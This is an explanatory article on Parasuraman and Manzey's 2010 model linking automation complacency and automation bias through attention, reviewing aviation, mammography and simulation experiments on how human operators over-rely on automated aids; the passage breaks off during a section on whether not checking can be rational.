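# Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 attentional account of automation complacency and automation bias

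## What are automation complacency and automation bias?

Automation complacency and automation bias are two ways people go wrong when a machine does part of their work. A complacent operator watches an automated system less than they should, so they miss its failures or notice them late. A person who shows automation bias accepts an automated aid's output instead of looking for the relevant information and weighing it. Much of the early research on both comes from aviation, where computers took over a large share of flying and navigating in the last decades of the twentieth century.

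Researchers had typically treated complacency and bias as separate subjects. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman of George Mason University and Dietrich Manzey of the Technische Universität Berlin surveyed the experiments on both failures and offered a single model to explain them. They argued that the two overlap because both depend on where a person's attention goes.

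The separation followed the kind of work each group of researchers studied. Those who studied complacency mostly looked at supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automated process and steps in when it fails, as a pilot does with an autopilot or an operator does in the control room of a chemical plant. Those who studied automation bias mostly looked at decision aids, which alert a person to a problem or recommend a diagnosis or an action. Examples include a collision warning and a program that suggests a route. Many jobs involve both kinds of work. A pilot who supervises the autopilot, for example, also receives warnings and recommendations from other computers on the flight deck.

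### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The 2010 review built on a framework that Parasuraman and Victor Riley published in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They defined automation as a machine, usually a computer, performing a function that a person used to perform, and they sorted the ways people deal with it into four categories.

Parasuraman and Riley defined *use* as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and the risk of the situation all influence that decision. But these influences interact, and people differ so much that the two researchers thought it hard to predict what a given operator would do.

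*Misuse* is relying on automation too much. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) traced poor monitoring to the operator's workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how noticeably the system displays its state. These factors could combine. A busy operator has little time to check a system that has worked the same way for months, and may miss a change if the only sign of it is one small symbol on a crowded panel.

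*Disuse* is neglecting automation or relying on it too little, and its common cause is an alarm that goes off when nothing is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley put much of the blame on designers who overlook the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs at all. An illustrative calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 case in 1,000, and that a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 faults, of which the detector catches 99. There will also be 99,900 normal cases, and 1% of those is 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

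99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09,

or about 1 in 11. The detector is accurate by most people's standards, and ten of every eleven alarms are still false. If faults were ten times as common, half of the alarms would be real with exactly the same detector.

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but the detector will then miss more faults. Where a missed fault could kill people, designers tend to accept the false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the result as a cry-wolf effect, in which operators come to ignore the automated advice and the person and machine together perform less well than they could. An operator who stops reacting to every alarm is responding sensibly to experience, which is part of why disuse is hard to fix by urging operators to use the automation.

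People also reject automation for reasons other than false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, cite an experiment in which 67% of college students ignored an aid's decisions even after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

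Parasuraman and Riley applied the term *abuse* to designers and managers rather than operators. Designers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and managers do so when they introduce automation without that regard. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation, made up of watching the machine and doing whatever it could not do. Their examples include a sensor that registers an aircraft's weight on its wheels and can block the pilot's actions when it fails, and a transit policy that refused train drivers manual control in bad weather and contributed to a collision.

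Abuse in this sense can lead operators to misuse or disuse automation. A designer who automates everything that is cheap to automate leaves a person to watch a quiet, reliable system for hours, which makes misuse more likely. Setting an alarm to catch every conceivable fault, without considering the base rate, floods the operator with false alarms and encourages disuse. After an accident, investigators will find that the operator failed to look or silenced a warning, but the decision that made this likely may date from years earlier.

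The 1997 paper had already linked complacency and bias by treating failures of monitoring and biases in decision-making as two results of misuse. The term "overreliance" describes what they have in common but does not explain how either comes about. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review added a proposed mechanism.

### Complacency

Writers on aviation used the word "complacency" long before they agreed on what it meant. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, defined it in 1981 as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion" (quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues). Investigators cannot observe such a state. Parasuraman and Manzey instead drew three features from existing definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and performance suffers as a result, usually because the person misses a failure or responds to it late.

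The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 fits all three. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind and current. The automated navigation system kept steering by that estimate. The officers on the bridge were responsible for monitoring the system and could have checked the ship's position by other means, including a separate radio navigation receiver, but they did not. According to Lee and See, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground off Nantucket.

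In this case the standard for monitoring is fairly clear, since comparing independent position fixes is ordinary seamanship. The standard is harder to set in other cases, because an operator who checked a nearly perfect system every few seconds would neglect other duties. Even someone who checks at a sensible rate will sometimes miss a failure that occurs between checks. A missed failure is therefore not proof of complacency unless we know how much monitoring the job required.

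The full definition requires that performance suffer, so if two ships' crews neglect their instruments to the same degree and the automation fails on only one ship, only that ship's crew meets the definition.

### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. They defined it as a tendency to use the automation's prompts as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case following the aid instead of checking carefully for oneself. The shortcut usually works because most automated aids are right most of the time. It leads to errors when the aid is wrong and the person has looked at nothing else.

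These errors take two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no prompt. For example, a driver might miss a clearly signposted exit because the navigation aid didn't announce it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the automation. For example, a driver might turn the wrong way into a one-way street, past a no-entry sign, because the aid gave that direction.

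The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 made something close to a commission error. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon into the flight computer, which returned a list of matching beacons. They chose the first, which belonged to Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards it and soon hit a mountain. The crew had treated the order of the list as a recommendation, although the computer had not explicitly made one.

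People can show automation bias without relying on an aid completely. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a range from adopting the aid's answer at once to merely giving it too much weight. In an experiment they cite, pilots who received a poor route plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

Bias and complacency overlap in omission errors. The driver who misses the exit was relying on the aid for a prompt and was also failing to watch the road for signs that the aid had gone wrong. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could be described in the same two ways. Commission errors look more distinct from complacency because the person acts on the aid's advice, but here too the person has not checked the information that would have exposed the mistake. This shared failure makes an explanation in terms of attention possible.

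Mosier and Skitka suggested three possible causes. First, people may be saving mental effort. Psychologists use the term "cognitive miser" for someone who spends no more thought on a problem than seems necessary, and an aid that supplies an answer makes it easy to stop thinking. Second, people may believe the aid has superior ability and defer to it as they would to an expert. Third, people may feel that they share responsibility with the aid. Individuals in a group often put in less effort because others share the task, and a person working with a computer may treat it as a colleague who is handling it.

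The three explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If checking takes too much effort, designers should make it easier. If people overestimate the aid, they need a more accurate understanding of how reliable it is. If responsibility is diffuse, making someone personally answerable for the outcome ought to help.

Dzindolet and colleagues found indirect support for the effort-saving account in experiments with students. The students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, a computerised "contrast detector" displayed its result before they answered. Their error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they followed bad advice more often than they rejected good advice. In other experiments, the students saw the detector's result only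 after answering. They then chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or on the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

So the same sort of aid produced mostly misuse when its answer came first and mostly disuse when it came second, as one would expect if a ready-made answer takes the place of thinking. But the comparison is loose, because the first figures concern judgements of individual slides and the last concerns a single choice about a reward. The results also give some reason to doubt that people defer to an aid because they think it superior. Some students heard that the detector was 60% accurate and others that it was 75% or 90% accurate, but the pattern was the same. However, they received that information only early on, and might have responded to it more if feedback had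 continued throughout.

### The folk-model objection

Some safety researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their leading example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific one. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they are hard to falsify, and that people soon apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

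The most damaging criticism of complacency as an explanation is that it cannot be falsified. An investigator may say that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, then cite the missed failure as evidence of their complacency. No accident could count against a theory used this way. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that human factors researchers should focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

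Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three concepts that Dekker and colleagues had attacked: mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that a large body of experiments supported these concepts and that researchers could measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They also held that the concepts are distinct from performance and can be falsified. They did not directly defend complacency, which was Dekker and Hollnagel's leading example.

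The dispute has continued since Parasuraman's death in 2015. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still object to treating people as components of a work system. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), which defends the field against other critics, calls the 2004 critique "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply. However, that judgement is about situation awareness and does not extend to complacency.

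The 2010 definition partly answers the objection because it describes what a person does, measured against a standard, rather than a state of mind. It avoids the circularity only if researchers can measure how much a person monitored without inferring it from the fact that they missed a failure. Researchers can do that by recording where people look, or which information they open before they decide.

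## What did the experiments reviewed in 2010 find?

### Monitoring alongside other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that people who rely on automation miss its failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simplified flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, each person did two tasks manually, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and managing the aircraft's fuel. An automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and the participant had to notice and deal with any it missed.

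The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. For some participants, reliability stayed at either about 88% or about 56% throughout. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the routine's failures, while those with variable reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

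The variable routine's average reliability fell between those of the two constant routines, so average reliability does not explain the result well. Consistency seems to have mattered more, because a routine that keeps changing gives people a reason to keep checking it.

In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So the failures were easy enough to see when people had time to look. But workload alone cannot explain poor monitoring, because the participants who detected 82% of failures had the same two manual tasks as those who detected 33%. Poor monitoring seems to have required both competing tasks and automation that gave participants no reason to doubt it.

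This helps to explain an earlier, opposite result. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, expected students to become dependent on a computer aid and mostly found that they did not. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, looking for conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. For half of the students, a computer announced conflicts but missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The 20 aided students detected these two conflicts in 35 of 40 cases, and the 20 unaided students detected them in 36 of 40.

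Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the aided students stayed alert because their instructions stressed their role as a backup. The 1993 experiments point to another reason, which is that the students had no manual task to draw them away from the screen.

The null result is also weaker than the detection rates suggest. At the first failure the aided students took 28 seconds on average to notice the conflict, twice as long as the unaided students. This delay matters because Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency covers late responses as well as misses. At the second failure the times were close, but only because the unaided students had slowed to 24 seconds. The aided students had improved only slightly, to 26.

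### How reliable is too reliable?

Even at its best, the routine in the 1993 experiment missed about one malfunction in eight, a failure rate no airline would accept. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran a more realistic version in which the automation failed only once in a session. About half of the participants who had several tasks to do noticed the failure.

Few experiments use only one automation failure, because each participant then provides a single result, detected or missed, and a precise estimate requires many participants. Most studies therefore present several failures in one session. This probably makes people look more vigilant than they would be at work, since detection tends to improve once someone has seen the automation fail.

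*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) proposes that aids that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts improve on unaided work when their reliability is above about 75%. This threshold concerns overall usefulness and does not show where complacency begins. The people who detected only 33% of failures in 1993 included some whose automated routine caught little more than half of the malfunctions, so complacency does not seem to require excellent automation.

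Better automation can also make people worse monitors while making the whole system safer. To take an invented example, suppose that 1,000 malfunctions occur. If the automation catches 90% of them and the operator catches 80% of the rest, then

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20

malfunctions go unnoticed. If the automation catches 99% and the operator, now less watchful, catches only half of the rest, the figure is

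1,000 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 5.

Although the second operator is more complacent, the second system lets through a quarter as many malfunctions. A low detection rate alone therefore does not show that the automation was a mistake. A low rate matters most where a single unnoticed failure could be catastrophic.

### Omission and commission errors

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a direct test of automation bias in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights with a total of 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges were always right.

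At the six events where the aid was silent, the aided students missed 2.44 on average, or 41%, while the unaided students missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave wrong instructions, the aided students followed them an average of 3.92 times out of six, which is about 65% of opportunities rather than of students. There is no comparable figure for the unaided students because they had no aid to follow. According to Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this and related studies, 23% of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions and one student followed none.

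The 3% miss rate makes the unaided students look more accurate than they were. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they responded correctly only 82% of the time, against 94% for the aided students. Part of the difference between 3% missed and 18% wrong comes from the scoring, which counted any response to one of the six critical events, right or wrong, as noticing it. Over all 100 events, the aided students still gave more correct responses, about 89 against 84, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

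Skitka's results also bear on the three causes that Mosier and Skitka had proposed. The aided students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow an aid because they believe it is superior. However, students made more errors if they thought the aid improved their accuracy or felt that it let them off-load responsibility. The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

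Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had about two dozen pilots of highly automated aircraft fly a simulator. During one flight, the automated alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs. Yet 67% of them remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there. A pilot's sincere report of having checked is therefore poor evidence that the check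 took place, which is one reason later researchers recorded what people looked at.

Mosier and colleagues also tested whether accountability would help, but telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that feeling accountable made them check more.

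The false fire warning experiment had no comparison group of pilots without an alerting system, so it does not measure how much the automation added to the error. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment that gives some idea, in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft shut down an engine, compared with only 25% of pilots who used a traditional paper checklist.

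### Cancers that the computer did not mark

A computer-aided detection (CAD) tool marks areas of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that may contain signs of cancer. The person reading the image decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the tool is wrong. They gave 20 experienced readers 60 real cases, 30 of them cancers, and chose the cases so that the tool had failed to mark the right area in 20 of the 30 cancers.

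The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, which surprised the researchers. To find out whether the tool had misled the readers or the cancers were hard for anyone to see, Alberdi and colleagues showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the tool's output. Where the tool had placed no mark anywhere on the images, the unaided readers detected 46% of the cancers and the aided readers detected 21%. These cancers were difficult to see, but the absence of marks seems to have made the aided readers much less likely to detect them.

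Because the second study was an afterthought, the researchers could not assign readers to the two conditions at random, and the groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Qualifications, the most obvious difference, do not explain it, since 12 of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, the most highly qualified group, against six of the 19 unaided readers. The aided readers' experience with the tool is a more plausible concern. All of them had already taken part in a trial in which it missed roughly three cancers in ten, but in the new set it missed two in three. They may have relied on it as much as its earlier performance justified.

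The tool also marked most images, including nearly three-quarters of the normal cases in this set. An image with no marks was unusual, so a reader could easily take the absence of marks as a sign that nothing was wrong. This resembles the omission errors in Skitka's experiment, but the instructions were different. Alberdi and colleagues had told the readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's output. Either some readers did not do this, or the absence of marks changed their minds about something they had already seen. The recall decisions alone do not show which happened.

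### Advice about what is happening and advice about what to do

An aid can provide information about a situation or recommend a response to it. Wickens illustrates the difference with systems that help pilots avoid collisions. A simple system shows all nearby aircraft, and a more selective one shows only those most likely to be a threat. A more automated system might suggest climbing or turning left, and an even more automated one gives a single command to climb. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the sensing, analysis, choosing and acting the machine does.

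In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two kinds of cockpit display meant to help pilots deal with ice. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can each cause a stall, but pilots can find it hard to tell which they are facing, and the wrong response is dangerous because the two stalls require nearly opposite recoveries. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that showed what to do, and some had no aid. Both displays helped when accurate, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, especially if their display issued commands.

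Ericka Rovira and colleagues found a related pattern in 2007, in a simulated military task. Eighteen participants had to match enemy targets with friendly units under time pressure. One kind of automation organised the relevant information, while three others recommended choices. The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. In the 80% condition, wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more than faulty information did. A recommendation lets people skip their own analysis, and they have less reason to do that analysis when the recommendations are usually good.

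In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Huiyang Li looked for the same trade-off across 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

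As the degree of automation rose, people tended to perform better while the automation worked (tau = 0.51, from 16 experiments) and worse after it broke down (tau = −0.34, from nine). Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People also tended to know less about what was going on as automation increased, but this relationship was weaker (tau = −0.29), and two of the 11 experiments that measured it found the opposite.

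The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. In these, tau was 0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become most vulnerable when automation begins to select actions for them. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have contributed to the −0.90, too few to establish a boundary.

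The meta-analysis also differs from the experiments on bias in its main measure of failure, which was how well people took over a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. An operator in that position may struggle because they have lost track of events or are out of practice, but they generally know that something is wrong, unlike a pilot who obeys a false fire warning. The meta-analysis counted errors like the pilot's as signs of poor awareness instead, and the evidence for that measure was weaker.

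One of the 18 experiments, which Wickens describes in his talk, comes closer to the situation in which a person must notice the failure. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand without guidance, steered it with a guidance line that showed the correct path, or used an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice and six trials with perfect guidance, the line on the seventh trial led into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near obstacles also failed. Participants with the autopilot had performed best until then but did worst on the seventh trial. Those who had the line but steered themselves kept much of the benefit, and the failure hurt their performance little.

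### Does the pattern hold for qualified operators?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students as participants. In 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that the lumberjack effect had little support among qualified people doing realistic work. They had studied licensed nuclear power plant operators in high-fidelity simulators, which reproduce the complexity of a real plant far better than a desktop task. More automation did not produce the expected loss of performance, and the operators' measured awareness of the plant improved.

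Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study could not support so strong a conclusion. Qualified operators are scarce and simulator time is expensive, so such studies tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect. They also questioned how the study measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators had judged whether particular readings, such as a pressure or temperature, had been important. Someone could answer correctly without knowing the value of the reading, or which way it was moving, when the automation failed. The operators had also reported that when the automation did more, they worked less well with it and felt more out of touch with the process.

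Jamieson and Skraaning saw no reason to dismiss null findings as uninformative, and suspected that the effect outside the laboratory was too small to matter. Both sides have a point, because a small study can miss a real effect, and an effect found in students at desktop tasks may not occur in a control room. A conventional significance test is a poor way to settle the matter, because a non-significant result does not show how strongly the data favour there being no effect. Bayesian methods can directly compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, and researchers could apply them to the existing data.

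The objection about measurement seems the stronger part of the reply, because it would still apply to a larger study. The operators' reports are harder to weigh, because the operators may have noticed a risk that did not affect performance in these scenarios, or they may have disliked a change to their work.

Experience alone does not seem to remove the problem. In another experiment that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After a run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third aircraft. Performance fell sharply at this first failure, but much less for the half of the participants who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see why the advice was bad. But the experiment did not compare degrees of automation,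 so it does not settle whether experienced controllers would show the full trade-off.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. In most laboratory studies the automation fails at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Operators at work often learn which conditions cause trouble and watch more closely then. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out that real automation can also work as designed and still cause an accident because a faulty sensor gave it false information, and they cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. An operator facing that kind of failure needs to understand how the systems connect, and few of the experiments on complacency or bias have tested that understanding.

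## How does attention connect complacency and bias?

When automation fails, the raw information it summarizes is often still available and would reveal the failure. An operator who has stopped looking at a pressure gauge will miss a fall in pressure if no alarm sounds, and will probably accept the diagnosis if the alarm indicates the wrong fault. The operator has neglected the gauge in both cases, and how the automation failed determines whether the error is one of omission or commission.

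The central argument of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is that attention connects complacency and bias. If this is right, we would expect people who make either error to have paid too little attention to the raw information.

### Looking and seeing

In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, some controllers missed it. These controllers looked at the radar display less often when they had the aid. The aircraft were visible on the radar throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that the aid drew attention away from the raw information.

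People can be complacent about automation even while looking at its display, so moving the display is not enough to cure complacency. In a 1997 study, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman superimposed the automated monitoring task on the manual task, so that the gauges lay where people were already looking. People still monitored the automation poorly. Similarly, pilots in a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens looked at the indicator that showed which mode the autopilot was in, then acted as if it were in a different one.

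Attention therefore has to include what a person does with the information after looking at it. This makes the argument harder to test, because an eye tracker shows only where the person looked.

### Recording what people check

Manzey's group in Berlin studied the problem with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems normally keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. When something breaks, a red light comes on and the operator must find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the order was wrong, the light stays red and the operator must try again. Throughout, the operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

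In most versions, an automated aid gives a diagnosis as soon as the light comes on. The operator can check it against the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, but must click to see them. Clicking on a tank, for example, shows its level for ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers know which data the operator opened before accepting the diagnosis.

To judge whether someone had checked enough, the researchers worked out which data would confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt. This gave them a normative model, a standard for how much checking each diagnosis required. The simplest faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two control actions, because only the system's response to those actions could distinguish between two possible causes. A person's score is the share of these necessary steps completed, so someone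 who opens three of four readings scores 75%. The score does not depend on whether the person caught the error, so it avoids the circularity that Dekker and Hollnagel had criticised.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used AutoCAMS to compare three aids. One only diagnosed the fault, one also listed the actions to take, and one carried out those actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. Fourteen engineering students worked with each aid and another 14 worked without one. All had spent a day learning the system and passed a test on it. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

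The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about the next one. Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The kind of aid made no significant difference, with six, seven and five errors in the three groups. This is not very surprising, because all three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis and differed only in what they did next.

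The 2010 review describes a comparison of three aids that Manzey's group first presented at a conference in 2008. The comparison has the same design and 43% error rate as an experiment reported more fully in 2012. They are almost certainly the same experiment, so they should count only once as evidence. The review reports that half of those who erred had opened all the data they needed, but the 2012 report gives 11 of 18.

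Only seven of the 18 students who erred had left out a necessary step. The other 11 are a problem for any account in which people simply fail to check. While the aid was working, the aided students completed 93.5% of the necessary steps on average. Over time they opened fewer of the useful but nonessential readings and kept opening the essential ones.

The students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading they opened, while those who accepted it went through the readings at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the students who accepted it had looked at the data without processing it. But people who notice a contradiction naturally stop to study it, so the extra time may only show who noticed, and it does not explain why the others failed to.

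### Three sources of commission errors

A second experiment tested 88 students, the same ones Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey described in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so these two reports also count as one. All the students used the most automated of the three aids. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked the student directly what the aid had proposed, which data the student had checked, and how the critical readings compared with one another.

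Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary data, and four had opened it all but could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student had opened everything and remembered it correctly but followed the aid anyway, and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the data they had checked.

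These answers correspond to three ways a trained person can follow bad advice. The person may check too little and never come across the contradictory information. They may look without seeing, opening the information but not taking it in. Or they may discount the evidence, understanding that it contradicts the aid but following the aid anyway. Skitka and her colleagues named insufficient checking and discounting in 1999. The Berlin experiments added looking without seeing, and they suggest that discounting is rare, at least among people who know the system well.

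The evidence that people look at a reading without taking it in is thin, however, because it rests mainly on the answers of four people. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was far too low. They may never have taken in the reading, or they may have taken it in and then misremembered it to fit their decision, like the pilots who recalled signs of an engine fire when there had been none. The questions came within moments of the decision, which makes a distorted memory less likely but does not rule it out.

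AutoCAMS records clicks but not gaze, so a student could also have opened a reading and barely glanced at it. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured gaze on the raw information itself, which in their study was chest X-rays. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether the X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each participant saw 24 X-rays along with advice that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had scripted the advice to be wrong on six. Half of the participants could also open a card with instructions on where to look on the X-ray and what to look for.

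The participants looked at the X-ray longer when the advice was wrong. With the card available they looked longer still, 5.1 seconds on average against 4.3, and their eyes moved between the advice and the image more often. Yet they rejected the wrong advice only 57% of the time with the card and 51% without it. The question had two possible answers, so someone guessing would have rejected half of it.

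These results fit the idea that looking at the evidence is not enough, but they do not establish it. Nobody read the X-rays without the AI's advice, and the wrong advice always came with the same six, so we cannot tell whether the advice drew attention away from the image or those six were hard to read. The researchers could adjust only roughly for the X-rays' difficulty. It is also unclear whether wrong advice generally attracts a closer look. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau's *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with students and artificial shapes in which wrong labels drew no more attention to the shapes than correct ones.

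### The integrated model

Parasuraman and Manzey's model starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive with a particular automated system. This tendency depends partly on the system, including how reliable and consistent it is, and partly on the person's attitudes to technology. Whether it affects behaviour depends on the situation, especially on how many other tasks compete for the person's attention.

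If it does affect behaviour, it produces an attentional bias. The person samples less of the raw information, or samples it with less thought. They then lose some of their situation awareness, because their picture of what is going on increasingly comes from the automation. This does no visible harm as long as the automation is right, but when it fails, the person is likely to make an omission or commission error.

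Two feedback loops then change the complacency potential. In the first, people become less careful. Each time the automation is right, they have slightly more reason to trust it without checking. Skipping a check saves effort and usually has no bad result, so they skip more checks, a pattern psychologists call learned carelessness. In the second, people notice that the automation has failed, so they trust it less and check it more.

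The second AutoCAMS experiment supports the loop that runs through failure much better than the one that runs through success. Of the 44 students who had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, two accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Learned carelessness would predict more errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses. But among the students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 made the error after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 made it after 20. These numbers are small, and the longest sessions lasted only about two hours, whereas carelessness at work may take months to develop. Still, the success loop relies more on plausibility than on these results.

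The same experiment shows why reported trust is a poor guide to complacency. After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They still opened 97% of the necessary data, compared with 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail. Parasuraman and Manzey had found only weak evidence linking complacency to reported trust. Slides from a 2021 talk at the National Academies likewise describe the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it as positive but often low, and warn against using trust as a stand-in for behaviour.

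Questionnaires on complacency potential have a similar limitation. They may help to predict who will monitor badly, but they do not measure monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* presents a newer questionnaire. When 475 people answered ten questions online, their answers formed two groups, one of which concerned attitudes to using automation to reduce workload.

The model also leaves out two causes of commission errors. One is discounting, in which a person pays attention to the contradictory evidence and understands it, but overrules it. The other is lacking the knowledge to check the aid. The AutoCAMS students had passed a test on the system, so the researchers could assume that anyone who took in the readings would see the contradiction. A new employee could study every reading closely and still not realize that the aid was wrong. The Berlin experiments suggest that discounting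 is uncommon among trained people, but they cannot show how often a lack of knowledge causes these errors elsewhere.

### Can it be rational not to check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. They wrote that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's aviation safety article *Complacency*). Even sensible monitoring misses some failures, so researchers who call someone complacent must show that the person monitored less than an ideal operator would have. An ideal operator would look at a reliable system less often than at an unreliable one.

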